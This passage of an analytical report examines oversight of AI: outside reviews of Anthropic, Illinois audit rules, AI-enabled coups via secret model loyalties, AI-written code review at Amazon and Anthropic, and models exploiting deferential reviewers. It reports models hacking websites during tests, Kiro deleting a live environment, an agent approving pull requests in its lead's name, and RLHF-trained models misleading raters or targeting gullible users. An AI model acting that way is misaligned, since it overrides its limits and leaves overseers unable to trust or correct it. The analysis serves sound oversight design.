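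Contacting only those five people could have biased the result even without pressure. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than intended, but nobody asked them, so corrections could only lower the apparent risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also criticised the wording of the survey, which asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. The 16 answers are much weaker evidence than 16 independent opinions would be, because the employees knew each other's work and the same model, and they knew from the survey that their answers would help decide whether stricter safety rules applied.

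METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research, rather than on Anthropic's argument. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. That is a serious problem for a release decision, because a company has to make it before the public has used the model.

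The outside review also came too late to affect the launch. METR began its review on March 6, when the model was already in public use, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, and delivered the review on April 27. Under their agreement, Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing, but it did not, and it removed nothing. METR was also free to tell people that it was doing a review, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

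### Inside and outside reviewers

Employees have advantages over outside reviewers. They can follow a model's training as it happens, question the people who built it, and read material that the company would not show outsiders. They also know which tests are easy to pass. The company doesn't have to negotiate access or confidentiality before giving a small internal team the authority to stop a launch.

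A competent internal team can still miss problems that nobody in the company is looking for. In 2026 Anthropic learned that its models had hacked real websites during tests in which they were not supposed to have internet access. The office of Rep. Casar of Texas noted in a letter (2026) that the earliest incident happened in April, but the company started searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argued that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the hacking. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

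No outside reviewer had found the incidents either. METR had studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, with access to their most capable models. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers only one month, which ended on March 16, before the first incident. A review that covers one month in twelve will miss most things that go wrong. Relying on the same outside reviewer is also risky for four competitors, because anything METR tends to overlook could go unnoticed at all four.

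Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had no outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can now demand one but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust should at least demand one next time. The report includes a review by Claude, which raised some real concerns, but Claude is the product under assessment and Anthropic trained it.

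The August report also shows why it matters who writes the standard, since a reviewer who only checks whether a model meets a threshold can't object when the threshold changes. One of Anthropic's thresholds used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new biological or chemical weapons. It now covers only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web points out that Anthropic says its models may significantly help people trying to make these weapons but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, and Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made sensible decisions about what to release.

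Some models never reach a release decision. The August report describes a model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release, though it is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. If a company reviews safety mainly before public launches, its own staff can work for months with its most powerful system under weaker checks.

### The audits that Illinois will require

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. The annual audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes large enough to qualify, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that auditors must have proven competence in the safety of advanced models and that, to keep them independent, neither side may have a financial interest in the other and payment can't depend on the result. Developers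 must give the auditor whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They must also publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

These rules would fix some weaknesses of the current voluntary reviews, since a company could no longer skip a year. But the audit is narrower than METR's reviews. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of "compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Auditors also assess the company's internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe, so a company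 that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass, as long as the framework covers the topics the law lists. Those topics include the risks of using models internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, but the developer can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the report. Suppose an auditor earns a profit of 20 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. Losing the client over a harsh report would cost the auditor 100, and the prospect of keeping that money works like the bribe in Tirole's model. A regulator could remove most of that pressure by assigning auditors itself, or by requiring developers to change them at fixed intervals.

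An annual audit will also cover models already in use. It can't replace a review before launch, but a company that expects an auditor to read its records has a reason to keep better ones. Surveys like the one of 16 employees would be harder to defend if an outsider were sure to ask for the original answers.

### When a plot needs fewer people

Auditors and second approvers are most useful when many people would have to cooperate to do something seriously wrong. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove the need for that cooperation. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials or engineers, and some of them will refuse or alert others. If AI systems can do their work, a few leaders could go ahead without their help.

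In one scenario, AI systems that obey the head of an AI company replace most of its researchers. The head then orders these systems to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve their users but act for the head when it matters. Those models help to build their successors and pass the loyalty on. Governments and armed forces eventually buy the successors, though no employee has seen the original order. Company leaders might also keep the most capable models for themselves, citing security, which would leave auditors with weaker tools for detecting the loyalty than the plotters had for hiding it.

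The more accomplices a plot needs, the less likely it is to stay secret. Suppose each person a plotter approaches has a 30% chance of reporting the plot and otherwise joins it. A plot that needs 20 accomplices stays secret with a probability of 0.7^20, or less than one in 1,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only two, the probability is 49%. Real plotters would have better odds, because they would approach their most loyal colleagues first and, as at Malmstrom, people in the same group often have the same reasons to keep quiet.

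Many of the remedies Davidson and colleagues propose would again raise the number of accomplices a plot needs. They want different human teams to control different stages of a model's development, even after AI could do all of it. One team might write the rules for the model's behaviour, another turn them into training data, and a third run the training. They also want several people to review all code used in development, though they concede in a footnote that two people could still conspire to write and approve malicious code. In the example, if separate teams raised the number of accomplices needed from one to seven, the plot's chance of staying secret would fall from 70% to about 8%.

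Other remedies don't depend on anyone refusing. Developers could compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights right after training and store copies of it in several places, which would reveal any later tampering. Outside auditors could search for secret loyalties, preferably with access to the training data. In an experiment the paper cites, teams with such access found a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model, while a team that could only ask the model questions did not. Security should also protect against a company's most senior executives, a much stricter standard than the one Anthropic described a month later.

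Davidson and colleagues accept that there is a real risk of a powerful leader removing these safeguards. But they argue that a leader can't cancel a government's oversight or a customer's contract alone, and that removing a safeguard is harder to justify if it imposes little burden and people understand its purpose. They also expect that many would-be plotters would act if they happened to have the means, but would not spend years dismantling controls. This seems plausible for most people, but is less reassuring about the few who are determined.

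Another difficulty is that sharing powerful AI widely, which they recommend so that no small group has it alone, also gives more people the chance to steal or misuse it, as in Sagan's problem with extra guards. They propose sharing more dangerous abilities with fewer people. The public could use AI that gives general strategic advice, while only trusted overseers, such as auditors and several branches of government, would have access to the most dangerous military abilities.

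AI systems that replace employees might also take over their role in refusing to help with a plot and reporting it. Davidson and colleagues suggest training the systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties into AI models and to alert independent people if anyone asks them to. A company could run thousands of such systems, so a plotter might face more potential informers than before. But they could all be copies of one model, and whoever controls its training could stop every copy from refusing at once, which isn't possible with a human workforce.

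The scenario assumes AI that outperforms top human experts, which did not exist when the paper appeared in April 2025, but part of the change it describes is already under way. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its main products and systems. This has made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, so it still needs its researchers. That leaves time to separate duties while there are enough people to share them.

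## AI-written code: second approval at Amazon and elsewhere

Software teams have long used a two-person rule called code review. An engineer proposes a change as a "pull request", which shows every line they want to add or remove. A colleague reads it and, if they approve, someone merges it into the team's shared code. Many teams set up their software to block merges without this approval. GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, describes the pull request as a social contract under which nothing ships until a person is willing to take responsibility for it.

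### When an agent uses its operator's account

An AI coding agent can write a change, test it and install it on live systems. If it acts with the permissions of the person who started it, computers treat its actions as that person's. Greiler points out in *From Peer Review to Self-Review* that the person who framed the task and directed the agent then also has to judge whether to trust the result. This is role collapse, since the operator is both the author and the only approver. The operator may still feel like a reviewer, because they are reading code that something else wrote.

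An agent can also supply the second approval. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) describes how Adam Manji, the technical lead of the financial startup Bashi AI, audited approvals from his own GitHub account. During the period when merges needed a second person, a coding agent submitted all 86 approvals from his account on his engineers' pull requests. GitHub recorded each one as his, and he had kept no note of which ones he had decided himself. For 71 of the 263 merges that needed approval, one of these was the only approval.

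Giving agents their own accounts would at least make the records accurate. GitHub stops its own agent, Copilot, from approving in a person's name, but it doesn't stop other companies' agents that use a person's login. Even with separate accounts, an agent's approval could still count towards the required number. Anthropic warns in its training material that this can happen on GitHub, and advises teams to require an approval from the people responsible for the code being changed.

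### The Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access in one region of mainland China to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows them what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February that the outage lasted 13 hours and that an AI agent had caused it. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention.

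Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, normally needs two people to sign off before it makes a change, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. In the incident the article covers, Kiro had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected, so it could make the change without a second approval.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that no customers had inquired about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event did happen, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

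The two sides disagree more about who is to blame than about what happened. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a fault in it, and a company can come to rely on that hesitation without noticing. Permissions that did no harm when careful engineers held them may become dangerous when an agent gets them.

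In response, Amazon made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the missing approval mattered. Like xAI before the edits to Grok's instructions, Amazon had required other people's approval, but one person's permissions were enough to get around the rule.

### Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site broke down for nearly six hours, and customers could not pay or see prices. It was one of four serious incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes". Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any change made with AI, according to the note. Roytburg adds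 that somebody deleted a reference to AI from an internal document before the engineers' meeting about the outages.

Amazon again disputed the reports. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews before deploying a change. Both accounts could be true if the two reviews applied to every change, whether or not AI was involved.

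By Amazon's account, the engineer made a commission error. A second reviewer would have caught it only if they knew the wiki was out of date. A reviewer who checked the same page or asked the same AI tool would probably have approved the change.

A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes also depends on engineers disclosing that they used AI, which the lawyers in *Lacey* did not do. If AI helps with nearly every change, senior engineers have to read nearly every change. Some Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had already left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon, which cut 16,000 office jobs that January, denied that the cuts had caused more outages. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argued that sign-off would only add to the workload of a much smaller team. Uber took a similar risk when it decided that a better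 tablet let one operator do the work of two.

### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

The best figures on reviewers' workload come from a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

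The firm did not reach its target until the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the firm labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. AI's share of the increase is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues' main estimate, a cautious one, is that AI raised each developer's output by 46%.

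Meanwhile, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of human reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often, on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

Applying these percentages to the growth in volume shows where the extra work went. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, the firm later had about 310:

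| What human reviewers did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but approvals without comment nearly tripled, and the number of changes that no colleague looked at rose ninefold. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change closely and found nothing wrong, but in the records this looks the same as approving it with little or no scrutiny.

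Some of the decline in human review was deliberate, because late in the study the firm began letting an AI review and approve some changes automatically. The firm's difficulty was the number of changes, and He and colleagues found no sign that reviewers approved AI-written code more readily than other code. Among changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge.

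*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, the share of pull requests reviewed by a second person stayed at about 80% from early 2024 when there was no visible use of AI, which suggests that reviewers were able to keep up. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with visible AI use. However, by June 2026 the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Reviewers may be giving less attention to all code, including code that people wrote themselves, although some changes with no visible AI use may also have been AI-assisted.

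### What reverts can reveal

In He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change caused trouble, so the share should have risen if the overloaded reviewers had been letting many more serious faults through. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out slower damage.

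Reverts mainly record faults that somebody notices soon and can trace to a particular change. A security hole may do no visible harm until an attacker finds it. Teams can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. He and colleagues estimate that AI users' bug fixes grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all their pull requests, but could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code.

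Review can therefore get much worse while the revert rate barely changes. Suppose a company reverts 2% of its changes, and its reviewers used to stop five dangerous faults in every 1,000 changes. If they now miss half of those faults, and one missed fault in ten leads to a revert, the revert rate rises from 2% to 2.025%. Nobody would notice that rise, but customers would receive two or three more dangerous faults with every 1,000 changes.

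The revert rate would also stay steady if AI reviewers were catching everything that people used to catch. To tell these possibilities apart, a company needs to know how many faults its reviewers miss.

### Anthropic hands most of the reading to machines

Anthropic has deliberately reduced human review of some of its code. In March 2026, it reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that each engineer's output had grown 200% in a year and that many pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads". Anthropic introduced a team of AI agents to look for bugs, but said approving a change was "still a human call".

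By October the company had gone further with its own coding agent, Claude Code. Claude writes about 90% of the agent's code. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang and two colleagues (2026) explain that machines now do most of the reading. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, "who can be the author". This would end the two-person rule for most changes.

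Claude first tests its work, and a second agent that did not work on the change reads it. Other agents then look for bugs, and still others vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate security review can block the merge. A classifier program estimates how risky the change is, which determines whether two people, one person or nobody must approve it. After the merge, Anthropic's employees try the new version before the public gets it, and the team can quickly undo the change.

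The developer paddo (2026) writes in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that a person must always approve changes to certain parts of the code, including billing and the automatic updater, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Exactly double the pull requests and a 40% lower share would still mean 20% more reverts in total. The result is encouraging, especially because the team had made reverting easier, which should push the share up. But the team also uses reverts and incidents to judge whether it has cut human review too far, and faults that nobody has noticed yet may not show up in either.

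Requiring no human approval for a low-risk change is better than requiring one that nobody has time to give properly. The records then show that nobody reviewed the change, and people can concentrate on code where mistakes would do more harm. But if the classifier underestimates the risk of a certain kind of change, every change of that kind can go through without a person reading it. The team could look for such errors by having people review a random sample of the changes that the classifier exempts.

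The new process also gives less protection against a dishonest engineer, because that engineer could be the only person involved. Only AI reviewers would then check the code before the merge, whereas Davidson and colleagues wanted several people to review code used in AI development. Claude Code is a product, not the software that trains Anthropic's models, but it runs on other developers' computers, so a malicious change could still do a lot of damage.

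Code review also teaches engineers how their colleagues' code works. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in mind. When the classifier refers a change to a person, that person may not know the surrounding code well enough to see what is wrong. Other companies can now adopt a similar arrangement, because Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lets customers set how many people must approve changes to each part of their code and where Claude may approve them.

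### When the author and the reviewers share a model

All the AI reviewers that Wang describes are Claude, as paddo points out, and so is the main author of the code. The agents that vote on a bug may all have the same blind spots, so their votes may not be independent.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that this is worse than the usual problem of some faults being hard for everyone to find. The training that leads a model to write a certain flaw also makes the flaw look normal to it, so a copy of the model is unlikely to flag it. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on flaws the coding model wrote by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of the flaws that people plant and 30% of those that a copy of itself writes, giving a ratio of 3. If the model writes a serious flaw in 20 of every 1,000 changes,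 six will get past the reviewer, while a test with planted flaws would predict two.

Hiring an outside company to review the code does not solve this if that company uses the same model. Even models from different companies are trained on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues showing that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

A small experiment by Zietsman (2026) shows that a different model can catch a bug that another repeatedly misses. Four AI tools from three model families each reviewed five short programs five times. Each program had one planted bug that broke a specialist rule. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini each caught a given bug either every time or never, so asking the same model again would have added nothing. One bug, which swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and for piston aircraft, was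 always missed by Claude and Codex but always caught by Gemini. Claude's reviews even stated that the swapped figures were the official ones. None of the tools ever caught a violation of a rule about medical diagnosis codes.

Five hand-picked bugs can't show how common such blind spots are. Claude caught every bug in every run of an earlier round that used textbook programming mistakes, so the blind spots may be limited to unusual rules that the models never learned properly.

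Paddo's records come from real work but are rough. Another company's model reviewed changes after Claude had reviewed them, and in 29 of 51 such reviews it found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice, and another let a user read someone else's files. But the serious bugs came from only about ten changes, Claude judged which findings were real, and some of the code was edited between the two reviews. The records also include no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

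Human reviewers lose independence too if they ask an AI to explain a change before they read it. If the author and the reviewer both use the same model, the records list two people, but most of the judgment may come from the model. In the English eye-tracking experiment, mammogram readers caught far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they could see its marks. Code reviewers may be just as easily influenced by an AI's explanation.

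Using a different kind of evidence is the surest way to avoid a shared blind spot. Automated tests based on the official rules caught all of Zietsman's planted bugs, although whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were. Such tests can check the code against its intended behavior, which a reviewer who sees only the code has to guess. They cannot catch a mistake that someone made in writing down the rule.

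### Load limits, seeded errors and override rates

He and colleagues advise companies to plan for reviewing code as carefully as for writing it. They recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that AI agents can overload human overseers faster than the overseers can intervene.

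A company could enforce such a plan by limiting how many changes one person may approve in a day. Suppose ten reviewers can each properly examine eight changes a day, and AI agents produce 200. Without a limit, the records might show 200 approvals, even though at most 80 of the changes were properly examined. With a limit of eight per reviewer, 120 changes have to wait. Managers then have to hire more reviewers, merge fewer changes or openly exempt some from review. The limit cannot make anyone read carefully, since a reviewer can still approve eight changes without examining them.

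Seeded errors, like the weapon pictures inserted into airport luggage scans, can show whether reviewers are reading. Software security contests use them too. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems had to find 63 planted security flaws without human help. Ghanem reports that they found 54 of them, along with 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. The organisers could calculate that the systems missed 14% of the planted flaws, but not how many real flaws they missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

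The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the test must not reveal them. Ghanem describes a code-checking model that scored 68% on a popular test for detecting security flaws. When researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples from the test, the model's score fell to about 3%.

A company can expose a reviewer who approves almost everything by planting a few errors in the code they review. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of planted errors and a careless one catches 20%. If each receives ten, and the company investigates anyone who catches five or fewer, it will wrongly suspect the careful reviewer less than once in 500 times and overlook the careless one less than once in 100 times. The software has to keep planted errors out of the live system even if the reviewer approves them. Afterwards, managers can tell reviewers which errors they missed, the kind of individual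 feedback that prevented loafing in the Berlin experiments.

According to paddo, Anthropic's Claude Code team turns every past incident into a test case and accepts a change to its AI reviewer only if the change improves the score. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating mistakes, but the tests cover only faults that someone discovered. They also don't measure the people who approve the riskiest changes.

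Companies can also track override rates, meaning how often people reject a change that the AI reviewer has passed. A rate of 1% could mean that the AI rarely makes mistakes or that people rarely look. Seeded errors help tell these apart. If people reject 1% of ordinary changes but 90% of seeded ones, the ordinary changes are probably good. If they reject only 5% of seeded ones, they are probably not reading the changes. Managers should not set a target for the override rate, because reviewers could meet it by objecting to trivial faults.

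## Whether an AI could exploit overseers who defer to each other

Reviewers in many of the earlier cases deferred to each other, but what they reviewed, such as a fingerprint, could not exploit this by choosing its examiner. An AI system that needs people to approve its work could exploit it, because the system might learn what kind of proposal a particular reviewer tends to pass. Once that reviewer approved such a proposal, a colleague who trusts them would approve it too.

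The worry that an AI could exploit deference among its overseers combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that deference may make a group easier to mislead, whoever is doing the persuading. Economic theory supports this under fairly clear conditions. The second is that training might lead an AI to benefit from deference without anybody intending it, and the evidence for this is mixed. The third is that an AI might exploit deference on purpose. The best evidence of a deliberate attempt is one incident, in which a single reviewer refused.

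### How one convinced member brings along the others

In Tirole's model of supervision, the worker had to bribe the supervisor. Tirole's later paper with Bernard Caillaud, *Consensus Building* (2007), shows that a sponsor who wants a committee to approve a project may not need to bribe anybody. The sponsor can choose which members to inform, and in the simplest version of the model, every member has to agree.

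Each member would either gain *G* from the project or lose *L*, and does not know which. The sponsor can give a member a detailed report. Studying it takes effort, which costs the member *c*, but reveals whether she would gain. She can also vote without reading it, based on her estimate *p* of the chance that she gains. Approving unread is worthwhile if the expected gain at least equals the expected loss:

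*pG* ≥ (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* ≥ *L*/(*G* + *L*)

If a loss would be four times as large as a gain, she has to be at least 80% sure. The working-paper version, *Consensus building* (2007), also derives when she would read the report. If *p* is below *c*/*G*, the project looks so unpromising that she rejects it without reading the report. If *p* is above 1 − *c*/*L*, she is so confident that she approves it without reading the report.

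The sponsor wants as few members as possible to study the report, since those who do may discover that they would lose. Suppose two members each see a 60% chance of gaining, which is too low for either to approve without reading the report. Their interests overlap, so if one gains, the other gains with probability 88%. The sponsor gives the report to only one of them. If she finds that she would gain and approves, the other member's estimate rises from 60% to 88%, and he approves without reading. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. It resembles the information cascades among fingerprint examiners, except that here the sponsor decides who reads first.

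With the cascade, the project passes 60% of the time. If both members studied the report, it would pass 53% of the time (0.6 × 0.88). If their interests were unrelated, a member could learn nothing from the other's approval, so both would have to study the report and the project would pass only 36% of the time. A sponsor therefore does best with a committee whose members have similar interests.

It also matters whom the sponsor convinces. The best choice is the most favourable member whose approval would still persuade the others. A member known to approve everything can't start a cascade, because she won't read the report and her vote gives the others no information.

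Adding a second member with a veto can make approval more likely, because a sceptic who would have refused alone may go along with a colleague. Suppose half of the potential members would study a report and have a 60% chance of gaining from approval, while the other half would refuse to read it but would follow a colleague who had. One randomly chosen member approves 30% of the time. A committee of two, each with a veto, includes at least one willing reader three times out of four, so it approves 45% of the time.

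The sponsor can do slightly better by keeping members unsure whether anyone has read the report. In the example with two similar members, a colleague's approval raises the estimate to 88%, but only 80% is needed. The sponsor can use up this margin by letting nobody read the report about one time in nine, which raises the chance of approval from 60% to 64%. This stops working if the members ask each other before the vote whether they have read the report, or if there is a record of who examined what.

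In this model, deference makes a committee easier to persuade without deceiving anyone. The member who studies the report learns whether the proposal serves her interests, and her colleague is right, on average, to follow her. To mislead the committee, a sponsor also needs proposals that the member who studies them will misjudge.

### When proposals suit the first reviewer's weak spot

Suppose 60% of an AI's proposals are good, and a reviewer approves one only if he is at least 80% sure that it is good. A colleague reviews each proposal before him. She approves 95% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, so when she approves, the chance that the proposal is good is:

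0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 88%

That is above 80%, so he signs unread, which is reasonable given what he knows.

Now suppose that the bad proposals reaching her are of a kind she misjudges, and she approves 90% of them. The true figure becomes:

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 61%

Her approval now barely raises the chance that a proposal is good above the initial 60%. He still signs, because he judges her by her record on ordinary proposals. Managers could notice that her approval rate has risen from 65% to 93%, but they might think the AI has improved.

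Blind review removes his reason for signing unread. If he doesn't know her verdict, his estimate stays at 60%, which is too low, so he has to read the proposal. The table assumes that he is normally as accurate as she is and that, within each kind of proposal, their errors are independent. It shows what happens to 1,000 proposals, of which 600 are good:

| Bad proposals | Second reviewer | Good ones approved | Bad ones approved | Share of approvals that are good |
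|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Signs unread | 570 | 80 | 88% |
| A kind she misjudges | Signs unread | 570 | 360 | 61% |
| Ordinary | Reads blind | 542 | 16 | 97% |
| A kind she misjudges | Reads blind | 542 | 72 | 88% |
| A kind both misjudge | Reads blind | 542 | 324 | 63% |

Blind review stops four fifths of the bad proposals that exploit the first reviewer's weak spot, unless the second reviewer has the same one. It also takes more work than it seems to, because the second reviewer, like the FBI's blind verifiers, can't receive only the items the first reviewer approved, or he would know her decision. If he sees every proposal, he reads 1,000 instead of the 650 she would normally approve.

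Random assignment works at an earlier stage, by keeping the AI from matching bad proposals to the reviewer most likely to approve them. If reviewers have different weak spots, and a lottery picks the first reviewer after the AI has finished the proposal, she will on average approve 20% of bad proposals again. About 88% of the proposals she approves will then be good, so the second reviewer can reasonably trust her approval, though for every 1,000 proposals submitted, 80 bad ones still get through.

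Choosing reviewers at random fails if the AI can keep resubmitting a rejected proposal to another random reviewer. A bad proposal has a 20% chance of approval on the first attempt but a 49% chance within three. With three attempts allowed, an approved proposal is good only 75% of the time, so the second reviewer should no longer sign it without reading it. A simple remedy is to show each new reviewer the earlier rejections, although this makes the review less blind.

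Deferring is still sensible in many situations. In this example, the second reviewer can be 80% sure that a proposal his colleague approved is good, as long as she approves fewer than about 36% of bad ones. Whether he should still read the proposals she approved depends on how much work that takes. His 80% standard implies that approving a bad proposal does four times as much harm as approving a good one does good. If he read the 650 ordinary proposals she had approved, he would stop 64 bad ones and wrongly block about 28 good ones. On average, each reading would gain about a third of the value of one good proposal, so he should approve without reading if the effort outweighs that gain. When the proposals suit her weak spot, each reading is worth about 1.2 good proposals. Deference therefore makes most sense when mistakes do little harm and whoever writes the proposals cannot learn the reviewers'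 habits.

### What training on approval can teach

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a separate program called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well on the reward model. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, training rewards the chatbot for sounding right. This can happen even if neither the developers nor the chatbot aims for it.

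In principle, deference could make this problem worse. Suppose an answer earns a reward only if two raters approve it, and a new way of arguing raises the chance of fooling either rater from 20% to 30%. If the raters judge independently, the chance of fooling both rises from 4% to 9%. If the second rater copies the first, the chance rises from 20% to 30%, so the same change adds twice as much to the expected reward.

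In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) appear to have observed ordinary training producing this kind of behaviour, though with individual raters and not pairs. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program to judge the results, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. The raters approved more of the models' work after training, but the work was hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The raters were not slacking, since they spent at least as long judging the models' work after training as before.

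A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how ordinary the training was. They found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story at all. The trained model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and its reward could not depend on correctness, so it could learn only to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues used the full stories and a newer model in one of the three set-ups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

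The replicators did not repeat the tests with people or re-run the programming task, in which the code had cut off about a third of the problems. Even when they restored the original cuts, the newer model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy, so the cuts alone do not explain the first result. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was meant to imitate real supervision, in which people lack the time to check everything. This resembles a second reviewer who approves work without reading it more than it resembles how a careful developer trains a model. Together, the experiments suggest that models learn to be accurate if someone in the process can check the answer, and otherwise learn to persuade.

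Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' reactions has produced misleading behaviour in real products. A likely example is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which used thumbs-up ratings and made the model flatter users. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured the effect of aiming for persuasion directly. Adding a reward model that favoured persuasive replies made chatbots about 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and about 2.2 points less accurate. Both effects are small, but in the direction the theory predicts.

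A model can also learn to treat people differently according to how easy they are to win over, which is close to what the example with the two reviewers requires. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained a small model on feedback from simulated users, some of them seeking therapy. Even when only 2% of users were gullible enough to reward harmful replies, the model learned to give them such replies while behaving normally with everyone else. If 2% of conversations are affected, a random check of 100 would miss the problem about 13% of the time. But the researchers had written the simulated users' gullibility into their backgrounds. A real reviewer's weaknesses would be much harder to detect, especially for a model that seldom sees the same reviewer twice.

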